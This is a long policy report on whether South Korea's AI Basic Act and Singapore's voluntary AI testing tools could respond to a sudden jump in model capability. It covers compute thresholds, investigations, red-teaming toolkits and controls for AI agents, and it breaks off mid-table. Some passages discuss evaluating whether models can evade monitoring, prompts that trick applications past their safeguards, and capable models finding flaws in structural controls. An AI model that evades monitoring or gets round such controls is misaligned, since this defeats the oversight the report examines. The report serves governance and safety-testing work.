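Under Article 40, the minister may open an investigation on learning of an actual or suspected violation of the duties on transparency, safety or high-impact AI, or on receiving a report or complaint of one, according to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). Korean startups lobbied against this provision because a single complaint from a user or competitor can be enough. But the complaint must allege a violation, and a model's danger alone is not grounds for an investigation.

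Once an investigation is open, officials can enter the company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents. Asia Economy reported that the ministry added Article 40 on the day a parliamentary subcommittee considered the bill, and told legislators that the article was meant for problems such as deepfake crimes. The powers suit that purpose, because inspectors can check company records to see whether a service labels its images. Records also show what safety tests a developer has already run, which would be useful after a capability jump, but Article 40 does not clearly require the developer to run new tests or to let the government use the model.

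The minister's strongest power is in Article 40(3), which allows orders to stop or correct a violation. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Cooley, states that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, but Shin & Kim describe an order that follows an investigation into a breach of duty. Their description fits the rest of Article 40 better, because only a violation can start an investigation. On that reading, the ministry can stop a company from breaking the Act, but it can suspend a service only when offering the service is itself the violation.

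Article 43 sets the fine at up to 30 million won, about $20,300. Shin & Kim list three grounds:

- The company did not tell users in advance that a service uses AI.
- A foreign company did not appoint the representative it needed.
- The company disobeyed an order to stop or correct a violation.

Only the first two lead directly to a fine. A developer that neglects its safety duty under Article 32 can be fined only after the ministry has investigated, issued an order and found that the developer ignored it. Japan's draft amendment works similarly. Cooley lists refusing an inspection as another ground for a fine. If Shin & Kim's shorter list is complete, a company could refuse an inspection without risking a fine for the refusal, and the ministry would have to prove a violation from other evidence.

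The fine is small for any company able to train a frontier model, so it gives such a company little reason to obey a Korean order. Japan's bill would reportedly allow fines about 30 times as high. A Korean order might still influence a developer that wants government contracts or good relations with Korean customers.

### What the grace period suspends

The ministry promised companies a grace period of at least one year, but published accounts disagree about what it covers. Cooley describes a delay in fines only, as does *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. Jie reports that the ministry would not carry out investigations either, and mentions no exceptions.

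The disagreement probably arose because the ministry widened its promise over time. According to Asia Economy, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told legislators in October 2025 that startups felt heavy pressure over investigations and that the government was considering a grace period. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree on 12 November, it still promised a grace period only for fines. The ministry extended the promise to investigations in a statement on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.

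The January statement should take precedence because it is later and comes from the body that decides whether to investigate. Digital Today reports that the ministry will investigate during the grace period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national-scale damage. The International Trade Administration describes the policy the same way. In practice, orders are also on hold, because they follow investigations and Shin & Kim expressly include them in the grace period.

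The duties have applied since January. According to 이근우, the ministry has suspended only the sanctions. This grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. It appears to rest on the ministry's announcement rather than on the Act, so the ministry could presumably change it without the Assembly's approval, although companies that had relied on it would object.

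The exceptions are of little use after a capability jump because they cover serious harm that has already happened. The best time to investigate a dangerous model is before anyone uses it to cause harm.

### A new model on a Monday

Suppose a foreign developer releases a far more capable model in December 2026. The developer has no office in Korea, but it had two million daily users there at the end of the previous year and has appointed a representative. Its own tests show that the model can break into company networks without human help, but nobody has reported any harm.

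On Monday the ministry can warn the public and ask Korean companies to repair their systems. It can send questions to the representative and invite the developer to a meeting. By the end of the week it could publish a revised safety guideline. None of this requires an investigation, and the developer can decline to answer without paying a fine. So far the ministry is in the same position as its Japanese counterparts.

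The Act gives the government no way to block the release. It contains no licensing system for new models and, as Shin & Kim note, bans no type of AI outright. The developer should have checked before launch whether the model was high-impact AI, but a general chatbot used for none of the purposes the Act lists probably is not.

Suppose an official notices that an AI service does not label the images it generates. This may violate Article 31 and would normally justify an investigation. During the grace period, however, the ministry has promised not to investigate cases like this one, in which nobody has died or suffered a serious violation of rights. It can still tell the developer about the missing labels and offer advice through its help desk.

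If the same release happened after the grace period, the ministry could open an investigation on Tuesday and demand documents through the representative. Its officials could not simply enter the developer's headquarters abroad. By Friday the ministry might have enough evidence of the missing labels to prepare an order, though companies normally have a chance to respond first. The order would require the developer to add labels but would not reduce the model's ability to attack networks.

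Article 32 would be more useful if the ministry concluded that the model was high-performance AI. The ministry could then ask for the developer's risk assessment and investigate if the developer had not submitted one. If the developer had no system for managing risks, the ministry might argue that offering the model was itself a violation and order it to stop until the system was in place. This is the strongest measure the Act plausibly allows. But a developer with a well-documented safety process could satisfy Article 32 and still keep a very dangerous model on sale.

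Suppose that on Wednesday attackers use the model to shut down a hospital and patients die. The exception for deaths would allow the ministry to investigate at once, even during the grace period. To issue an order, the ministry would still have to find that the developer had broken one of the Act's duties, which the attack itself would not prove.

In December 2026, the ministry could therefore use only warnings, requests and advice to respond to the model itself within the week. After the grace period, it could also begin a compulsory investigation, but it could issue a binding order by Friday only if the violation were obvious and it worked unusually fast. Changing the decree to cover the model would take about two months, judging by the July amendment.

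### Critics of a narrow law, and the ministry's reply

Min, a privacy lawyer, argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the first draft decree, released in September 2025, had turned the law into "an empty shell". Min complained that the ministry had postponed the penalties and then kept the number of companies affected as low as it could. The ministry had declined to add areas to the high-impact list, set a training threshold ten times the European one, and excused many businesses from measures that the developer of their model had already taken. Min expected the privacy law to be the only effective means of regulating AI in Korea.

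Min overstated the length of the grace period, describing it as several years when the ministry later promised at least one. Min's broader criticism has held up well, since the ministry extended the grace period to cover investigations after Min wrote, and its officials said that no existing model fell under the rules for frontier models.

In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) objects instead that the ministry used the decree and guidelines to change whom the law protects, rather than seeking an amendment to the Act. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who took part in the debate, favours separate rules for each industry. In Park's account, the ministry wanted to reduce overlapping rules and the burden of compliance. Under the decree and guidelines, businesses that apply AI, such as hospitals, became in many cases protected "users", although they often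 have more control than the developer over how the AI affects people. Patients affected by the AI have less protection because the main duties refer to users.

This matters for speed as well as fairness. When a model suddenly improves, the businesses that apply it are often the ones that can switch it off, restrict it or put a person back in charge. If the ministry treats such a business as a user, it must direct its orders to a developer that may be abroad and may know little about how the business set up the system. The ministry has already narrowed the Act's effect considerably without the Assembly, and in principle it could also widen it within the Act's limits.

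Other critics think the law is too demanding. Lee cites a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply. Lee nonetheless wants higher fines and a timetable for phasing in enforcement, and argues that the Act's requirements are more about paperwork than about whether the resulting systems are safe.

The ministry replies that the Act is a starting point. Kim Kyeong-man, the official in charge of AI policy, told reporters in January that the law had passed not because it was perfect but "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." The Act does give Korea definitions, a responsible ministry and a procedure for issuing orders, and Japan has yet to legislate for such a procedure. But these will help in an emergency only if the government has built on them beforehand. The July changes mainly promoted the use of AI, particularly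 in the public sector. The draft notice on safety incidents would add real obligations, but only for high-performance AI.

### Confusion about who is covered

Companies were still unsure in the autumn of 2026 what the Act required of them. By late September, eight months after the Act took effect, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, according to the Korean newspaper Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). The ministry had already published a guideline on transparency in January.

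At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer 강지원 gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications (ZDNet Korea, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). The bank provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it could claim that it does not "provide" AI and is not an AI business operator. It might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI, even though lending is on the high-impact list. 강지원 did not endorse that reading and wanted the law to rule it out. The lawyer also asked whether the list covers insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions other than hiring.

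정준화, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, can take many steps in a short time, so it may be hard to tell after an accident which step went wrong. In 정준화's view, the Act does not adequately address how developers and operators should share responsibility or how victims can obtain compensation. The researcher suggested keeping records so that investigators could reconstruct an accident, but cautioned against adding rules before assessing their costs.

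This uncertainty would delay a response to a capability jump. The ministry can investigate a company only if it can name a duty the company may have broken, and a company with good lawyers will dispute whether that duty applies. Sudden progress makes such disputes more likely because companies start using AI for tasks the drafters did not consider. Guidance could settle some of these disputes in advance. Electronic Times reported that on 6 November Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of the presidential committee on AI strategy, promised a common direction for all ministries' AI legislation, centred on the Basic Act. Ha wanted to make the rules more predictable for companies. The same work could save the science ministry time in an emergency if it also settled which ministry acts first when a new model threatens banks, hospitals and power companies at once.

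## Whether Korea's compute threshold would catch a sudden jump

The safety duty for frontier models in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applies only above a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model whose capability jump came from a much larger training run would probably cross it. But developers can also achieve a jump with better training methods, or by giving a finished model more time to work on each problem. A model improved in these ways could stay below the threshold however dangerous it was.

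### What the trigger requires and who applies it

A system counts as high-performance AI only if its developer trained it with at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it poses a grave risk to people's basic rights. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The Korean news agency Newsis (2026) lists the three conditions together in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, and ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's briefing, confirms that a system must meet them all. The technology and risk conditions therefore exempt some models above the compute threshold, but they cannot bring in a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

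Several English accounts, including those by ZwillGen, Min and Lee, misstate the figure as 10^26 operations "per second", which confuses a total with a rate. The mistake is easy to make because people use "FLOPs" for both. A developer with 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second can perform 10^20 operations a second, and would reach a total of 10^26 in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Performing 10^26 operations every second would take a million times as many chips, so on the mistaken reading the law would apply to no one.

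The enforcement decree sets the compute threshold, but the science minister seems to have considerable influence over the risk criteria. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's account of the drafts, the ministry's safety notice combined the compute threshold with additional risk criteria. BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) dates the first draft notices to 17 September 2025, and BSA was still commenting on a draft of the safety notice on 24 August 2026. For those 341 days, developers knew the threshold but had no final notice explaining how to apply it.

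A developer must judge for itself whether a model qualifies, because it cannot ask the minister to decide, as it could for high-impact AI. In September 2025, the government said that no Korean or foreign model met the compute threshold but that it expected some to do so soon, Asia Economy reported. The government does not appear to have named a covered model since.

### How to estimate the operations in a training run

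Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text in its training data can estimate the total with a short formula:

*operations* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

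Take a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

That is 60% of Korea's threshold. To reach it, the developer would need to train a model of the same size on about 83 trillion tokens, or one with 333 billion active parameters on the same amount of data. The original model's training compute would be six times the European Union's threshold.

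The formula covers pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks, and a cumulative total should include this stage too. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another six. Our hypothetical developer could therefore have the model generate and learn from about 25 trillion tokens of attempts before the total reached 10^26.

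Hardware records provide a second way to estimate the figure. If the developer had 25,000 chips, each running at 40% of a maximum of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster would perform 10^19 operations a second and take about 69 days to reach 6 × 10^25. An inspector with access to the company's records could compare the two estimates and ask about any large gap.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that many of the models used considerably less, and that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and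 other work after pretraining.

Anthropic did not say which models were below the line, only that most were, so the disclosure does not show whether Claude Mythos Preview or any other particular model would have met Korea's compute condition. It does show that a developer can advance the frontier without meeting that condition. Article 32 imposes no safety duty for such a model, whatever its effect on basic rights.

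According to a note by the software developer Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The Korean government made a similar forecast that September. Larger models may well have arrived, but many of the best results came from models below the threshold.

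Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in training methods, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His post also compares models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. At the index's earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that ten-point gain is nearly eight months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149.

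These comparisons are rough because loss is not the same as compute and the index scores came from different test set-ups, but they show how much capability a developer can add after pretraining. Loss can also improve faster than capability. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability did not speed up to match. Researchers disagree about why. A government that watched only one of these measures could miss a real jump or react to one that had not happened.

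### How capability can jump below the line

A more efficient training method lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives filtering training data as one example. The developer can then train an equally capable model for less money, or spend the same amount and get a better one.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the operations needed for a result that first took 10^26 fall quickly:

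| Time after the first result | Operations needed | Share of Korea's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10^26 | 100% |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 41% |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17% |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3% |

If a developer kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, its models after a year would match one that would have needed 5.4 × 10^26 with the old methods. Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If Korea adopted the European figure of 10^25, about 15 months of progress at this rate would cancel the change. To keep pace, the government would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its value every year, and each amendment to the decree takes about two months.

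These calculations treat efficiency as a single number that applies to models of every size, which is probably too simple. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that some improvements are worth far more in large training runs. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 in experiments with 10^15 operations and 28 in experiments with 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives a factor of about 91. A developer with a small budget might therefore gain less than sixfold from a year of new methods. The table's last row is the least reliable because its training run is tiny by frontier standards. The problem matters less for a large laboratory working just below 10^26 operations, since it can use methods that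 help only at scale.

Steady sixfold annual progress would not itself count as a capability jump, but several improvements arriving together could produce one. If one method cut the necessary computation to a third and another cut it to a quarter, and the savings multiplied, a new model could benefit from a twelvefold efficiency gain. That is almost 17 months of ordinary efficiency progress in one release, with no increase in training operations.

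The threshold also doesn't count computation that a model uses after training. A user can let the model reason for longer, run many copies or start again after each failure. In the hypothetical model above, producing one token takes about 4 × 10^11 operations. Even if this computation counted, an attacker who used 100 million tokens on a single target would add only 4 × 10^19 operations, or 1/2,500,000 of the threshold.

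Repeated attempts can make success much more likely when an attacker loses little by failing. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on AISI's simulated intrusion were the 30% seen in the first tests, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 97% chance in ten. Real attempts are not fully independent, because the same obstacle may block all of them and a defender may notice the first. But users can still raise a model's practical abilities by spending more on running it, without changing its total training compute.

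Rules on how companies deploy AI would deal with this more directly. Kim Hyun, a legislator from the Democratic Party, and 11 others proposed a bill with such rules in June 2026. It would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Such limits could restrain a capable agent however much compute its training used, though a criminal running a model independently would ignore them.

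### The case for counting operations

The threshold's defenders can argue that it allows earlier warning than any test of a finished model. A developer plans its training run in advance and knows roughly how many operations it will take, so a law could require notice before the new capability exists. Officials would not have to guess what the model would be able to do, and if the run lasted two months, they would have that time to arrange access and prepare tests.

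Counting compute is also easy and fairly objective. An inspector can check logs without running the model or agreeing with the company about what makes it dangerous. When the ministry chose 10^26, it took into account foreign practice, including the American use of the same figure, so a developer working in several countries may already keep the necessary records. With a fixed number, most small companies can also be sure whether the rule applies to them.

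Korea's version gives up part of this advantage. A developer can know its total compute halfway through training, but it may not know whether the model gravely threatens basic rights until someone tests it. The developer could also argue that finding software flaws is a general skill and that any threat to rights comes from the attacker. The ministry might win that argument, since an attack on a hospital plainly endangers life, but applying the rule would no longer be as simple as counting compute.

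The total is also much harder for outsiders to check than for an inspector with the logs. Outsiders seldom know a frontier model's size or how much data its developer used, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The ministry can open an investigation only if it suspects a violation. A developer that reports 8 × 10^25 operations is claiming that it falls below the threshold and that the duty doesn't apply, and officials may have no grounds to suspect otherwise without the records they would request in an investigation.

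Before the Act took effect, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, asked Korea to drop the threshold. It argued that compute measures the resources that go into a model but is a poor guide to the effects of using it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold set for language models could miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Small, inexpensive adjustments after training can also change a model's impact. Anthropic's disclosure has since strengthened this case considerably.

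ITIF adds that faster chips and more efficient methods make any threshold outdated. Faster chips make 10^26 operations cheaper, so more developers can cross the threshold. Korea's conditions on technology and risk could exempt the harmless models among these. More efficient methods let a developer reach a given capability without crossing the threshold. This is the more serious problem in a sudden jump, because Korea's conditions do nothing about dangerous models that stay below the threshold.

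backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another forum user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. That is a fair defence of keeping some threshold. If the most dangerous models still come from the largest runs, a count of operations will give warning of them, at least until better methods bring the same abilities within reach of smaller runs.

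### Testing models or designating them

A law could instead attach duties to any model that reaches a given score on a test of cyberattack skills, for example. Such a test measures the danger much more directly than compute does, and would apply to an efficient model as readily as to a large one. Newsis reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in September 2026, with outside evaluation and safety checks each time AI reaches a certain level of capability. Kaplan favours combining several measures, which Radar Digital describes as tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how far AI takes part in developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring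 its own safety risks.

Testing a model takes longer than reading its total training compute from a log. Even METR's routine measurements take a week or two. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. If they allow a model one short attempt and an attacker later gives it a hundred long ones, the official score will be too low. Tests become too easy as models improve, and success against an undefended simulation can exaggerate the danger.

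ITIF recommends that Korea's AI Safety Research Institute test models after companies deploy them. This would reveal failures that appear only in real use, such as in a hospital or a bank. But it would start too late to respond to a sudden jump, since attackers could have the model by the time testing begins. The institute would do better to test models before release and repeat the tests afterwards. Testing before release would require access to unreleased models, which Korean law does not clearly let the government demand.

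On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other legislators proposed a bill that would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Designation would rely on official judgement. According to 안, the sponsors want to protect the public and essential infrastructure. They argue that powerful new models have made such threats real, and that the current Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models or the cyber threats they create.

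The bill's test suits this problem better than Article 32's. A model that can break into power companies' networks clearly concerns public safety, so officials could designate it without first having to argue that the danger is a threat to basic rights. They could also designate a model months after its release if it turned out to have unexpected abilities.

| Trigger | When officials could act | Dangerous models they might miss | Harmless models they might cover |
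|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Before training ends, if the law requires notice | Efficient models and those that improve with more running time | Very large models with no dangerous skills |
| Capability test | One to two weeks after getting access, if tests are ready | Models with untested skills or too little time in the test | Models that succeed only against undefended simulations |
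| Designation | Possibly within days of receiving good evidence | Models that officials have not heard of or hesitate to name | Models whose dangers officials overestimate from early reports |

Designation could be the fastest way to impose a duty on a model that already exists, but only if the law was already in place and the evidence was available. In the first days after an announcement, officials may have little besides the developer's claims, so a company that boasts about its model would be easier to designate than one that keeps quiet. Political pressure could also distort the choice, and a foreign developer might suspect that the government was protecting Korean rivals. Clear criteria, a right to reply and an expiry date would reduce those risks, but they would also slow the process somewhat.

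The government could get more from all three methods by using each for a different purpose. A compute threshold set well below 10^26 could trigger a simple duty to notify the ministry before training ends. Notification would give the institute time to prepare tests, and a dangerous result could justify designation. The government would also need the power to designate models below the threshold. Without it, a developer with an unusually efficient method could produce a sudden jump in capability without having to tell anyone.

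## Singapore's voluntary testing toolkits and the binding laws behind them

Singapore has no general AI law, so its officials have no compute threshold to lower and no statutory list of high-impact uses to extend. The government offers companies free, voluntary tools and guidance for testing their AI, and relies on older laws on cybersecurity, finance and online content when it needs to compel someone. After a capability jump, the tools could be used to make an assessment and the older laws to issue a binding order, but only if the tools measure dangerous capabilities and the laws apply to the right company.

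### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, launched a trial version of AI Verify with the privacy regulator on 25 May 2022. AI Verify combines a checklist with testing software. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now runs the project.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under 11 principles, with 17 checks on safety and only one on explainability. For each check, a company describes what it has done and names its evidence. For example, one transparency check is whether the company has an internal policy on what to tell consumers about its AI, and the evidence is the policy document. Staff can complete the checklist, or the company can hire an outside auditor. The completed checklist is a record of the company's procedures, so a company could complete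 every check honestly and still run a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

The software tests the AI itself, but only older kinds of AI, such as a model that sorts loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, the user loads a saved copy of the model and test data. The software then compares inputs with outputs, without examining the model's inner workings, and produces a report with charts. The foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists tests for fairness, explainability and robustness on models that learned from labelled examples. These tests would reveal almost nothing about a frontier model, and few frontier developers would hand over a copy of one.

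The foundation extended the checklist to generative AI in May 2025. It has a separate tool for technical tests of language models, Project Moonshot, which it launched in May 2024. According to AI Verify Foundation's documentation for the tool, users enter an access key from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or write a short piece of code to connect their own application. Moonshot then tests the system through benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmarks work like exams with fixed questions. One example in AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* is a true-or-false question on whether nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is Indian and comes with braised chicken. In red-teaming, people or another AI model try to provoke bad answers.

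The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot Primer* (2024) presents local control as an advantage. Companies run Moonshot on their own machines, can add their own questions, and decide who sees the report. This encourages them to test sensitive products, but also lets them keep poor results from the government.

### The starter kit and its pass marks

Moonshot produces scores, but a company still has to decide what to test and which score is good enough. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide to making those decisions for applications built on large language models (LLMs). Version 1.0, released in January 2026, covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that trick an application into ignoring its safeguards. IMDA's 2025 consultation draft covered all of these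 except biased decisions, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*.

Each organisation sets its own pass mark, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that writes poems. IMDA recommends fixing the mark before testing, so that nobody adjusts it to suit the result. For content such as terrorist material, it recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark.

Litmus, a testing service for government chatbots, offers 1,600 prompts and has a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, so a chatbot that faced all of them could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. Its developers accept this because most members of the public don't attack chatbots, but still investigate any failure that could seriously mislead someone. A similar tolerance would be a mistake in a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

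Small tests also miss rare failures. IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. If an application answers 100 prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

According to a footnote in the kit, detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That figure is too low. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The correction strengthens IMDA's argument that benchmarks alone cannot find rare failures and that companies should also use red-teaming.

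If an application fails, IMDA advises the company to find the cause, fix it and test again. The company doesn't have to report the failure or postpone its launch unless a law requires it to.

### Testing an airport chatbot

Changi Airport Group's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The testing company Prism Eval examined it in 2025, and IMDA describes the exercise in the starter kit.

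The airport and the testers began with their main concerns, which were users' safety, public trust and the airport's reputation. They turned these concerns into six categories of bad behaviour, including misinformation, illegal activities and hate. Prism Eval's software then sent prompts to AskMax that were designed to provoke such behaviour. Another AI model scored how unsafe or misleading each reply was, and the software used the scores to write better attacks. It repeated this cycle and then produced a map of the attacks the chatbot was vulnerable to.

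Under the starter kit's method, the airport would also test whether ordinary answers are correct. Suppose a traveller asks how to claim a tax refund, and a full answer would contain eight factual claims. AskMax gives five, and four of them are right. Its precision is 4/5, or 80%, and its completeness is 4/8, or 50%. An airport might care more about precision, because a traveller can ask a follow-up question if an answer is incomplete but may miss a flight if it is wrong.

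If the results were poor, the airport could test individual components to find the fault, such as a filter letting harmful replies through or the chatbot retrieving the wrong documents. It could then repair that part and repeat the tests. The tests cover only what AskMax does for its users, so a chatbot could pass them all while running on a model that an attacker could use to break into the airport's network.

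### The assurance pilot and sandbox

AskMax was part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places. The pilot involved more than 100 people and ten industries, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The testers worked in March and April, and the organisers published 17 case studies on 29 May.

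The rules required an outside tester and an application already in use or about to be. Testers had to examine both the application and any model underneath it. The main finding was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Shameek Kundu, who heads the foundation, said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust", according to an article published by EDB, the government's economic development agency.

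The pilot showed that outside testing is practical for companies that want it. It can't show how safe AI applications in Singapore are in general, because the participants volunteered. The need for experts also limits how fast testing can expand in an emergency. The pilot's 16 testing firms covered 17 applications in about two months, whereas a frontier model could be in thousands of applications within a week of its release.

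In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation followed the pilot with a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also matches companies with testers. Regulators may join as observers unless the company objects, and they are not expected to offer any certainty about how they will apply their rules. The foundation presumably chose these terms to attract companies that would otherwise stay away. But they also mean that a regulator may never learn of a serious weakness that a tester found.

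The foundation also accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time. The accreditation covers their technical competence but not ongoing monitoring or later changes in the systems they test. The government could call on these firms after a capability jump, though a firm that is good at testing chatbots may have no experience measuring cyberattack skills.

### What these tools could show about a frontier model

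The foundation designed the pilot to shift attention from the safety of models to the reliability of the applications built on them. That was sensible for a country with many more AI users than frontier developers. But it means Singapore's tools measure application reliability, which is the wrong measure for a government that wants to know what a new model can do.

IMDA's recommended benchmarks include tests of knowledge about Singapore's law and general facts about South-East Asia, as well as tests for harmful content and resistance to malicious prompts. The part of Meta's CyberSecEval 4 that IMDA recommends measures whether an attacker can manipulate the application, rather than whether the model can hack. Britain's AISI, by contrast, tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could take over a company network.

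The tests of harmful content come a little closer to measuring dangerous capabilities, since they cover chemical and biological weapons. But they check whether an application answers harmful requests, and a model that refuses may still contain the knowledge. A criminal who removes or bypasses the safeguards gets the full capability. IMDA acknowledges that benchmarks may miss "emergent behaviours from the underlying models".

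A much more capable model would probably do well on many of these tests because it would make fewer factual errors and follow its safety instructions more reliably. An official who looked only at Moonshot scores could conclude that the new model was safer than the old one, even though it would be far more dangerous if misused.

Moonshot accepts new questions, so the government could add some about cyberattacks in advance. But a set of questions and answers can't replace a simulation like AISI's, which required a network of computers to attack, software tools for the model to use, and time for 32 successive steps. Singapore's AI Safety Institute would be a better place to build such a test than a toolkit for businesses. Any test also requires access to the model, and the government told Parliament on 5 May 2026 that it did not have access to Mythos Preview.

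Singapore's tools would be most useful after a new model's release. Companies often replace the model inside an application with a newer one, and IMDA recommends checking that the new version is at least as safe as the last. A bank with a good set of tests could run them on the new model within a day or so. It might find that the model answers questions better but is easier to trick into revealing customers' data. The tests would protect the bank's customers, but they wouldn't stop an outsider from using the same model to attack the bank.

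### The framework for AI agents

Josephine Teo, Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced a framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published the current edition, version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 20 May, 118 days after the launch, and updated it on 5 June.

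IMDA advises organisations to limit risks before they deploy an agent, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", meaning what it can access and do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself. An agent that can read a customer database but not change it has a smaller action-space than one that can do both. An agent that needs a person's approval for every payment has less autonomy than one that makes payments which staff check only afterwards.

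The distinction between structural controls and controls that rely on instructions is the most useful part of Singapore's guidance for a sudden jump in capability. If a company has denied an agent any access to its payment system, that limit normally still holds after the company installs a far better model. An instruction not to make payments is weaker, because it works only if the model follows it. Version 1.5 adds advice on choosing between the two types of control. Structural controls are safer when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, although a very capable model might find a flaw in those too.

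The release date of version 1.5 suggests that a thorough revision of soft law takes about four months in Singapore. The release came 43 days after the Mythos announcement, but that gap is not a fair measure of response time, because IMDA attributes the changes to feedback from more than 60 companies. Its list of the main changes includes risks from groups of agents and new case studies, and does not mention a jump in capability.

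Like the testing tools, the framework is voluntary. But organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Following the framework doesn't excuse a company whose agent leaks personal data, because the privacy law still applies.

### Who can receive a binding order

Singapore's binding powers come from laws that mostly do not mention AI. The ones most likely to matter after a capability jump are these:

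| Law | Who must obey | What the authorities can order | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
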